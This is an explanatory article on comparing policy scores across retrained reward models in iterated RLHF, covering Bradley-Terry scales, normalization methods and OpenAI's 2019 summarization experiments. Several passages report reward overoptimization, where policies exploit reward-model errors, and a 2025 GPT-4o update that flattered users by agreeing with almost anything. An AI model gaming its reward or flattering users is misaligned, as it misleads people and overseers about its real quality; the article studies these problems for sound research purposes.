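# Comparing policy scores when the reward model is retrained between rounds of RLHF

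## How iterated RLHF works and what its scores are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single number. They then train the language model to produce responses that get high numbers. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat this cycle, and each repetition is called a round. In each new round, they collect fresh comparisons, retrain the reward model on them and train the language model against the new version. The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that produces responses to prompts.

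At the end of each round, the training log shows an average reward. Suppose a team reads 1.2 in one round and 0.4 in the next. The policy may have got worse, or it may have improved while the new reward model gives lower scores to everything. The team can't tell which from the log, because each average came from a different reward model.

### From a pretrained model to a reward

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train a pretrained language model to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The later stages depend on this one because, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024, *RLHF Deciphered*) point out, reinforcement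 learning makes little progress from a poor starting point when there are as many possible outputs as there are in text.

Developers then collect preference labels by sampling several responses to one prompt and asking a labeller which is better. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, so labellers read less for each comparison. The labels are noisy (InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time), so a model of their choices has to predict probabilities.

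The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the training loss from it in a few steps. Give each response i a positive strength p(i), and let the probability that a judge prefers i to j be p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide top and bottom by the numerator, and the probability becomes σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. In other words, the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores. The reward model itself is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Developers adjust its parameters to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all labelled pairs of

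−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. Scores of 7 and 5 give the same loss as scores of 2 and 0, so the loss does not determine the zero point. The next section discusses the zero point and the separate problems with the unit.

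Then the policy trains against the reward model. It generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. During this phase the reward model stays frozen. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, so that the quantity to maximize is

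r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces y in answer to x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference. If β is 0.05 and the policy gives some response a hundred times the probability that the reference does, the penalty is 0.05 × 4.6, or 0.23, and a reward of 1.2 counts as 0.97. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) says the term discourages the policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of outputs and keeps responses close to the kind on which the reward model was trained.

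### Why developers retrain the reward model

The second purpose matters because a reward model learns from responses that an earlier policy produced, and training then changes the policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave this as their reason for retraining. Once the policy differs a lot from the model that supplied the comparisons, the reward model is scoring text unlike anything in its training data. The difference can be as simple as length. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, note that responses grow much longer under PPO, so a reward model trained on short answers ends up scoring long ones. Chaudhari and colleagues add that the initial model's outputs mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model's training data contains few examples of the high-reward responses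 that the policy is trained to produce.

More labels on the old policy's responses don't necessarily help, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains. With unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's responses, training finds the reward model that best fits human preferences on those responses. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, a different one generally fits best on the new policy's responses, and more old data won't produce it. In the paper's toy example, an action is a point in a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The network ranked pairs of actions well when the initial policy had generated them. As the policy changed, that accuracy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose for a while and then fell.

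Overoptimization means training against a reward model until its score rises while real quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced it on purpose. They trained a series of summarization policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse, and at the far end the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy really has got better at earning reward, but the reward no longer matches what people want. The problem may not show up in the training logs. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model agree with almost anything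 users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after release. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

The direct remedy is to sample from the current policy, have people label the new responses and retrain the reward model. That takes a lot of labelling, so Ackermann and colleagues tried reweighting the old comparisons to resemble the new policy's output. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons and their method beat them in 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model, a larger fixed model that stands in for human judgment. Their method also moves the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds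 of the improvement came without retraining the reward model.

Retraining can also fail to correct the reward model's errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, those responses fill the next batch of training data, and the retrained reward model keeps the error or makes it worse. In the paper's small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective. A new version is therefore more relevant to the current policy than the old one, but not necessarily more accurate.

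A reward does not always become less reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward for a small language model. Across 25,600 answers from the model as it changed, the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. But those tasks had an answer key, so the experimenters could check every answer. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, and developers usually learn that a reward model has become unreliable by asking people for new judgments.

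### Two rounds, step by step

In round 1, the team starts from the supervised fine-tuned model and samples pairs of responses from it. Labellers choose between the responses in each pair, and the team trains reward-model version 1 on their choices. The team then trains the policy against version 1, with the fine-tuned model as the KL reference. The policy's score at the end is 1.2. A policy score is the average reward that one reward-model version gives a policy's responses on a set of prompts, excluding the KL penalty.

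Round 2 begins with responses from the round-1 policy. Labellers compare these, often alongside responses from older models. The team adds the new comparisons to the old ones, as Stiennon and colleagues did, and trains version 2 of the reward model on the combined set. It then trains a policy against version 2, starting either from the round-1 policy, as Ackermann and colleagues do, or from the fine-tuned model again, as Lang and colleagues do. The new policy's average reward is 0.4. Both 1.2 and 0.4 are same-round scores, meaning that each policy was scored by the reward model from its own round.

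| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Can it stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Comparisons of the fine-tuned model's responses | The same, plus comparisons of the round-1 policy's responses | No |
| Reward model | Version 1 | Version 2 | No |
| Policy | Trained against version 1 | Trained against version 2 | No |
| Prompts for scoring | A chosen set | The same set or a new one | Yes |
| KL reference | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model or round-1 policy | Yes |
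| Outside judge | People or a separate model | The same or a new one | Yes |

Real projects are less uniform, so "round 5" in one may involve a quite different amount of training from "round 5" in another. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO. Stiennon and colleagues changed their data collection and training procedures as labels accumulated, instead of running identical rounds. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), a round contains two policy updates and one reward-model update.

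A team can choose how to handle the items in the lower half of the table. If it brings in harder prompts in round 2, the average reward can drop even with the same policy and reward model, so using a fixed set of scoring prompts removes one explanation for the fall to 0.4. The best choice of KL reference is less clear. Gauthier and colleagues treat it as a fixed base model in their theory and note that practical systems may use the previous round's policy. Updating the reference each round lets the policy change more, but the KL divergence then measures only the drift since the last round instead of the total. An outside judge, which takes no part in training, can be a group of labellers with unchanged instructions or a frozen judge, a model whose version and prompt stay the same between rounds.

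### Three uses of a reward score

The same number does different jobs in all this, and most of them survive a change of reward model without trouble.

The reward model's score serves mainly as a training signal. PPO compares the reward for a response with the reward it expected for that prompt, and makes the response more or less probable according to the difference. If every score rises by 5, the expected reward also rises by 5 once the estimate has caught up, so the direction of training stays the same. When Ackermann and colleagues switch to a new reward model, they retrain the part of PPO that estimates expected reward from scratch. The unit matters somewhat because β trades reward against KL divergence. If all scores double, the same β gives the KL penalty half as much weight relative to the reward. However, developers can retune β for each version without a common scale.

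Developers also use reward scores to choose among candidates within a round, such as checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). Ouyang and colleagues chose their supervised fine-tuned model this way. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, but further passes improved both the reward-model score and people's ratings, so the score was a better guide to those ratings than the loss was. They also used the score to choose between introductory prompts that two of them had written for plain GPT-3. Because the same version of the reward model scores every candidate, the ranking doesn't depend on the score's zero point or unit. Overoptimization can still make the ranking misleading. Among checkpoints trained against the reward model, the highest score may belong to the one that exploits the model's errors most. None of the candidates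 in these examples had been trained that way.

Only a record of progress across rounds needs a scale that survives retraining. Write r1 and r2 for the two reward-model versions and P1 and P2 for the two policies, and let r2(P1) be the average that version 2 gives the round-1 policy, with the prompts held fixed. The drop in the log then splits into two parts:

r2(P2) − r1(P1) = [r2(P2) − r2(P1)] + [r2(P1) − r1(P1)].

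The first bracket compares the two policies under one reward model. The second compares the two reward models on one policy, and it can be large even if the policy never changes. The two entries in the log, 1.2 and 0.4, determine only the sum of the brackets, −0.8. If the round-1 policy would score −0.3 under version 2, the new policy has gained 0.7 under that version, and the change of reward model lowered the score by 1.5. If the round-1 policy would score 0.9 under version 2, the new policy has lost 0.5, and the change of reward model lowered the score by the other 0.3.

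## Why two reward models share no zero point and no unit

Preference labels constrain only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to both scores fits the labels equally well. Even the size of the difference depends partly on how consistently people label and how long developers train the model. Two versions of a reward model can therefore predict exactly the same human choices while one gives a policy an average score of 1.2 and the other gives it −0.6.

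### The zero point

Take a reward model r(x, y) and any function c(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the response y. Add the two to get a new reward model, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses y1 and y2 to the same prompt,

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = [r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The Bradley-Terry probability and the training loss depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Two reward models that agree on these differences therefore predict the same choices and have the same loss on any set of labels, so collecting more comparisons can't distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

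Since c can take a different value for every prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. Suppose a reward model adds 5 to every answer to a coding question and subtracts 3 from every poem. On a scoring set with equal numbers of both, these offsets add 1 to the average. If three quarters of the prompts are coding questions, they add 3. The change in the mix of prompts would by itself raise a policy's score by 2 points.

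A shift that differs by prompt does no more harm to training than a uniform one. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies this quantity by e^(c(x)/β) for every response to the prompt, and the common factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, therefore treats all reward functions that differ by such a c(x) as equivalent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that ambiguity in a reward function is harmless for a given use if every function that fits the data leads to the same result. Adding c(x) leaves the optimal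 policy unchanged but changes the reward recorded in the training log.

A trained reward model's zero point is largely accidental. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), for example, each reward model starts as a copy of a pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialized last layer. Training on comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't align the resulting zero points.

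Statisticians who use the Bradley-Terry model to rank a fixed list of items choose the zero by convention, either setting one item's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, because a poorly chosen reference item adds its own uncertainty to every other item's score.

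Even with a convention for setting the zero point, the zero can drift between rounds. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each labelled pair, so that it can take a meaningful median across reward models that would otherwise each have their own zero. The penalty pulls the average score of a prompt's labelled responses towards zero. In iterated RLHF, however, round 2 adds comparisons of the round-1 policy's responses. If those responses are better than the older ones, zero now corresponds to a higher standard, and the round-1 policy's score falls although the policy hasn't changed. Centring every version of the reward model on the same fixed responses avoids this, and OpenAI normalized its reward models along these lines in its 2019 experiments.

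Labels that compare responses to different prompts would remove some of the freedom. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. A label that compares an answer to prompt x1 with an answer to prompt x2 depends on c(x1) − c(x2), so enough of these labels would fix the prompts' zero points relative to one another. The reward model as a whole would still have one free constant, which could differ between two versions.

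### The unit

The unit is less arbitrary than the zero. Suppose people compare the same two responses many times and choose response A with frequency p. If d is A's score minus the other response's score, the average loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The slope of the loss with respect to d, the reward for response A minus the reward for response B, is σ(d) − p, where p is the fraction of people who choose A. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(d) = p, or d = log[p / (1 − p)]. The best gap is about 2 if people choose A 88% of the time and about 1 if they choose it 73% of the time. Doubling the second gap would raise the loss, because the reward model would then predict 88% instead of 73%.

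A gap of 1 therefore has a definite meaning, but that meaning depends on the labellers as well as the responses. Suppose the labellers in round 2 work faster than those in round 1 and make more mistakes. Given the same two responses, they choose A 73% of the time instead of 88%. The same improvement is then worth 1 point under version 2 instead of the 2 points it was worth under version 1.

Sun and colleagues state the underlying assumption that each response has a true utility and each annotator judges that utility plus a personal bias. If the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution with scale s, the probability of choosing the first response is σ((u1 − u2) / s), where u1 and u2 are the utilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the usual Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to s = 1. Setting s = 1 in the formula does not make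 annotators equally noisy. The fitted score is u/s, the utility divided by the noise scale, and u and s cannot be estimated separately from any number of choices.

The same problem appears when a score combines several qualities. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a user's choices to infer how much the user cares about each of several reward dimensions. In their model, the log-odds of a choice are a weighted sum of the differences between two responses, divided by a temperature that sets how random the choices are. Say response A is 1 point more accurate and half a point less concise than response B. With weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on concision and a temperature of 0.2, the log-odds are (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 2. With weights of 3 and 2 and a temperature of 1, they are (3 − 1) / 1, which is also 2. Only the ratio of weights to temperature affects the choices,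 so Shen and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the weights to sum to 1.

Dividing by a single number doesn't always undo a change in noise. Suppose 40% of the labels in round 2 are coin flips and the rest are as careful as before. A pair with a gap of 2 in round 1 then gets a gap of about 1, but a pair with a gap of 4 gets only about 1.3, because the coin flips limit how one-sided any set of labels can be. Developers also sometimes stretch gaps on purpose. Meta's Llama 2 training, for example, added a margin to the loss for pairs that labellers rated as clearly different.

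Perfectly consistent labels make the unit harder to find than noisy ones do. Skalse and colleagues compare noisy choices, whose randomness follows the logistic rule with a known temperature, with noiseless choices, where the better option always wins. Unlimited noisy choices show how far apart the options are, because close options produce more mistakes. Noiseless choices show only the order, so multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves them unchanged. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result for noisy choices relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

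Real preference datasets often resemble the noiseless case. Sun and colleagues point out that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the chosen response has won every time. The loss for such a pair, −log σ(d), is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Wu and colleagues give the general condition, which dates from 1957. The best-fitting scores exist and are unique only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

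A reward model's parameters are shared across all pairs, so it doesn't set each gap separately. When similar pairs have conflicting labels, the gaps stay finite. But if the network is flexible enough to order every training pair correctly, the gaps can grow for as long as training continues. If gradient descent adjusted a single gap directly, the gap would grow roughly logarithmically, so late in training each doubling of the number of steps would add about 0.7. Developers keep the gaps finite by stopping early or penalizing large parameters, and these choices help set the unit. If every pair had the same gap, that gap would be about 1.05 when training stopped at a loss of 0.3, and about 2.25 at a loss of 0.1. A team that trains version 2 for longer than version 1 may get larger gaps for that reason alone.

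### Splitting a change in the log

The difference between two same-round scores mixes all of this with any real change in the policy. To separate them with the two-bracket formula above, the team in the running example needs the round-1 policy's score under version 2. Suppose the team scores that policy's saved responses with version 2 and gets −0.6.

| | Reward-model version 1 | Reward-model version 2 |
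|---|---|---|
| Round-1 policy | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Round-2 policy | Not measured | 0.4 |

The logged score fell by 0.8, but under version 2 of the reward model the new policy scores 0.4 and the old one scores −0.6, a gain of 1.0. The logged score still fell because the change of reward model lowered it by 1.8.

The lead of 1.0 does not depend on version 2's zero point. Adding c(x) to version 2 raises both policies' averages by the same amount if they answer the same prompts, so the difference between them does not change. A team can therefore safely compare two policies when the same reward-model version scores them on the same prompts, though overoptimization against version 2 may still have inflated the lead.

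If the two versions differ only by a shift, adding the 1.8 back correctly puts the new policy at 2.2 on version 1's scale. If version 2 also has a different unit, so that r2 = a × r1 + c(x) for some positive number a, the new policy's lead under version 1 is 1.0/a. It would then score 1.7 under version 1 with a = 2, and 3.2 with a = 0.5. The three scores in the table aren't enough to determine a, but the new policy stays ahead whatever its value. If the team scored the new policy with version 1 and got less than 1.2, no prompt-by-prompt shift combined with a single change of unit could explain the result.

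The same average lead of 1.0 can correspond to different win rates. If the new policy's response scores exactly 1 point higher on every prompt, version 2 of the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. If it scores 4 points higher on half the prompts and 2 points lower on the other half, the average lead is still 1.0, but the predicted win rate is 55%.

### Same order, different averages

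Two reward models can put all responses in the same order and still disagree about which policy is better. Suppose version 1 scores three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, at 3, 1 and 0, and version 2 scores them at 3, 2 and 0. A policy that always produces B averages 1 under version 1 and 2 under version 2. A policy that produces A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 under both, so it is ahead under version 1 and behind under version 2. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to get the order right, which is true for picking the best of several responses, but an average also depends on the gaps between scores.

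One remedy is to replace each score with a rank. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) draw responses to the same prompt from a reference policy and record the share that a given response beats, counting ties as half. This share lies between 0 and 1, and any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves it unchanged. They also scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a helpfulness reward model and found that the relation between raw scores and ranks varied from prompt to prompt, so a single formula would not convert scores into ranks for the whole dataset.

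Ranks have three limitations. With 100 reference responses per prompt, the paper's error bound puts the estimated share of reference responses that a response beats within 0.14 of the true share, with 95% probability. A response that narrowly beats every reference response gets the same score of 1 as one that beats them all easily. Ranks also give two versions of the reward model a common scale only where the versions agree about the order of responses.

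### Reward models trained on the same data

Reward models often rank responses differently, even when no new labels are added. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, that differed only in their random seed. They then trained each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their mean accuracy was 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on assistant dialogues (standard deviation 0.6 points).

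Despite this agreement, when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored 16 responses to a prompt, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Shifting the scores or changing their unit can't cause this, because neither changes which response scores highest. On the summarization task, the rank correlation between reward models also fell during RLHF, especially with a weak KL penalty. It was lower for reward models from different pretraining runs than for those that shared one. Changing the reward model's base model between rounds will therefore probably lead to more disagreement than keeping the old one.

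Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much reward scores for the same response vary. They trained one reward model, based on the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, on about 50,000 preference pairs and stopped when the loss reached 0.3. Then they froze the network, added nine more output layers and trained all ten on the same data. The variance of a response's ten scores ranged from 3 to 14, a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.7. This spread is large, since a gap of 2 between two responses' scores means an 88% preference for the higher-scoring one.

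The gap between the chosen and the rejected response also varied across the ten reward models, so they differed by more than a constant shift. The paper interprets this as meaningful disagreement about preferences, but part of it could be a difference in units, because ten reward models with identical rankings and different units would also give varying gaps. The size of the spread is also hard to generalize from this experiment. The ten output layers share one frozen network, which removes many of the differences that separate training runs would produce. They also trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may reflect each layer's initial weights. The models' picks among 16 responses are better evidence that their rankings differ.

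### Preferences that run in cycles

So far the difficulty has been that many scales fit the labels, but sometimes none does. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a single score per response would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

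*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the exact condition under which scores can reproduce all the choice probabilities. Around every loop of compared responses, the log-odds that each response beats the next must sum to zero. Here each step has odds of two to one, or log-odds of 0.69, and the sum is 2.08.

Cycles don't require labellers with opposed tastes. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in reward multiplied by the attention the labeller gives to that comparison. If every comparison gets the same attention, the scores all shrink or grow by the same factor, which only changes the unit. If some differences are easier to notice than others, the log-odds around a loop of comparisons no longer sum to zero. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly best, B second and C last. With a moderate amount of noise, labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time,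 A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model that sees the three pairs equally often ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

Xing checked how large the effect is in practice using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two language models' answers. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, weighted by how often each pair appeared, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where a Bradley-Terry model was true and only sampling noise produced cycles (p = 0.008). A single score per model therefore misses a real but small part of the variation. The data combine many voters and many kinds of prompt, which can create cycles without any limit on attention, and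 they concern whole models instead of single responses.

Even a small cyclic part makes a reward model's ranking depend on which pairs people compare. If comparisons of B with C make up only a tenth of the data in the earlier example with A, B and C, and the rest is split evenly between the other two pairs, the fitted model now ranks A first. Retraining on a different mix of comparisons can therefore reverse the order of two responses even if no labeller's preferences change.

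## OpenAI's 2019 experiments: normalizing twenty successive reward models

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization policies at OpenAI, replacing the reward model nineteen times during a run. Each new reward model could have used a scale with a different zero point and unit, so the team rescaled every version to give the original language model's responses a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. They measured progress by asking people to compare the current policy's responses with the original model's.

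### Twenty reward models in one run

The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. On two style tasks it continued an excerpt from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. On two summarization tasks it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR. Labellers saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best. The reward model gave response i a probability of

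e^r(i) / [e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4)]

of being the pick. With only two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and picks among four leave the zero point just as free as pairwise choices do.

The team tried two ways of collecting labels. In the offline version, every label concerned the original model's responses, and one reward model served for the whole run. In the online version, labels on the current policy's responses kept arriving during training. Before the policy could generate its nth training response, the team had to have

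l(n) = L0 + (L − L0) × [1 − (1 − n/N)²]

labels. Here L0 is the number of labels at the start, L is the final number and N is the length of the run, 2 million responses. If labels came in late, training paused. The formula asks for most of the labels early. Halfway through the run, labellers must have supplied three quarters of those that come after the initial batch.

The team trained the reward model once before the run and 19 more times during it, at evenly spaced label counts. If those retrainings divide the later labels into twenty equal batches, the first would come after about 51,000 responses, the tenth after about 586,000 and the last after about 1.55 million. The policy would get a new reward model about every 50,000 responses at first, and the final version would stay in use for more than a fifth of the run.

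Each retraining went back to the original language model, gave it a new, randomly initialized output layer and made one pass through all the labels so far. Version 12 therefore inherited neither its zero point nor its unit from version 11. To keep the scale consistent, Ziegler and colleagues used

normalized score = [r_k(x, y) − μ_k] / σ_k,

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of version k's scores for the original model's responses. Under every version, a score of 2 means two standard deviations above the original model's average response.

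Training needed a stable reward scale because two settings stayed the same while the reward models changed. One was β, the weight of the KL penalty, which was 0.03 on TL;DR and 0.1 on the news articles. The other was a score of −1 for any summary without a line break in the required place. On the normalized scale, −1 is one standard deviation below the original model's average, so it works as a penalty. If a new reward model had scored ordinary summaries around −5, the policy could have scored higher by leaving out the line break.

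The team tracked progress with human comparisons instead of the normalized reward. Throughout the run, some labellers received two responses from the original model and two from the current policy, and again picked the best of the four. The share of picks that went to the current policy measured its improvement over the original without depending on any reward model's scale.

The team also added these validation comparisons to the reward model's training set. They gave direct evidence about the distance between the original model's summaries and the current policy's, which the other labels did not, because those only compared responses from the same policy. A policy's normalized score is this distance, measured in standard deviations.

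Labellers' rating scales can also drift. In an earlier version of the task, labellers rated responses from 1 to 10, and Ziegler and colleagues found that the ratings shifted during training as labellers got used to the changing policy's output. A summary that got a 7 early in a run might get only a 6 later. Even good labellers used the scale differently, so the team had to normalize their ratings too. Comparing old and new responses directly avoids both problems.

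In one test, the team knew the true reward because it had replaced the labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The classifier always picked the most positive continuation. The team could then plot the classifier's score throughout training, on a scale that never changed. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated picks, a small policy learned nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score.

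### Whether retraining helped

Retraining appears to have helped on summarization. The paper's introduction reports that labellers preferred the online TL;DR policy to the offline one 71% of the time. Its table of results gives 64% for the same comparison and 65% for news articles, with each policy trained using 60,000 labels. A majority of three labellers decided each comparison in the table. Each figure covers 1,024 articles, so the choice of articles adds an error of about 3 points either way. On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels, the two methods were about even, with the online policy winning 50% of comparisons on cheerfulness and 52% on description.

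Chance differences between training runs are a bigger source of doubt than the choice of articles. The TL;DR policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 15,000 labels 79% of the time, but won only 40% of comparisons with the one trained with 30,000. More labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so chance can probably produce a difference of 10 points from an even split. The online policy's lead on TL;DR was 14 points by the same measure. Its similar lead on the news articles makes the result more credible, but Ziegler and colleagues didn't repeat the runs, because having people evaluate several runs would have been expensive.

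The labellers may also have rewarded copying. The online policy copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on the news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, yet they liked a baseline that copied the first three sentences even more. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 TL;DR summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But they suspected that some labellers were checking for copying because it was quick to do. Every version of the reward model learned from these labels, so neither retraining nor normalization could correct any bias toward copying.

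A fixed formula has a stable scale, but its ranking of policies can be the opposite of people's. ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, ranked the online policies below the imitation-trained models on both datasets. Labellers, however, preferred the online policies 97% of the time on TL;DR and 80% on the news articles.

After these experiments, Ziegler and colleagues recommended against continuous retraining. A bug in any part of the system could break the whole run, and the team often noticed drops in label quality only after training had finished. They suggested collecting labels in large batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches the following year, and the rounds of iterated RLHF follow the same pattern.

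### Ways of setting the scale

In the running example, the round-1 policy scored 1.2 under version 1 and −0.6 under version 2, and the round-2 policy scored 0.4 under version 2. Suppose the fine-tuned model's responses average 0.2 under version 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and −2.6 under version 2, with a standard deviation of 2. The 2019 method then gives the round-1 policy (1.2 − 0.2) / 1 = 1.0 and the round-2 policy (0.4 + 2.6) / 2 = 1.5. The logged score fell from 1.2 to 0.4, but the normalized score rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The round-1 policy can serve as a check because both versions scored it, and its normalized score under version 2 is also (−0.6 + 2.6) / 2 = 1.0.

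Researchers still use this method. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares ordinary reward models with versions hardened against adversarial text. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores on the initial policy's responses to all the training prompts.

Two later OpenAI projects fixed only the zero point, and they used human-written responses to do it:

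adjusted score = r(x, y) − average score of the human-written responses.

After training the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues shifted its scores so that the dataset's reference summaries averaged 0. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. A positive average therefore means that the reward model scores the policy above the human writers. But setting the zero does not fix the scale. Suppose the human writers had the same averages as the fine-tuned model in the running example. The policy's adjusted scores would then be 1.0 in round 1 and 3.0 in round 2. Its lead over the human writers would seem to triple, but half of the 3.0 would come from version 2's wider spread of scores.

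The prompts also need to match. InstructGPT's demonstrations answered both customers' prompts and prompts written by labellers, but its reinforcement learning used only customers' prompts. A policy exactly as good as the demonstrators could therefore average something other than 0 in training if the reward model generally scores responses to customers' prompts higher or lower than responses to labellers' prompts.

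Anthropic used held-out samples to set the zero in 2022, when it compared reward models of different sizes. Its researchers noted that scores from different reward models should not be compared directly, since only relative scores have meaning. They took several thousand samples that the reward models had not trained on, and subtracted each model's average score on them:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − average score of the held-out samples.

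This removes the same overall shift as the previous method and also leaves the unit unchanged. The researchers added that they may have used different held-out samples for unrelated plots, so even two adjusted scores from the same project don't necessarily have the same zero point.

A fourth method sets a separate zero for each prompt. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe how they trained ChatGLM, an assistant used mainly in Chinese. Its reward model gave very different scores to different kinds of task, and to different prompts within a task, so a high score did not reliably mean a good response. Before training, they generated one reference response y_ref to each prompt, and then they rewarded the policy with

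r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref),

minus the usual KL penalty. Any prompt-dependent shift c(x) appears in both terms and cancels. When they trained with and without the reference, under the same settings, the reward rose in a similar way in both runs. That fits the earlier result that c(x) doesn't affect which policy is best. With the reference, however, the reward started near zero and training was steadier.

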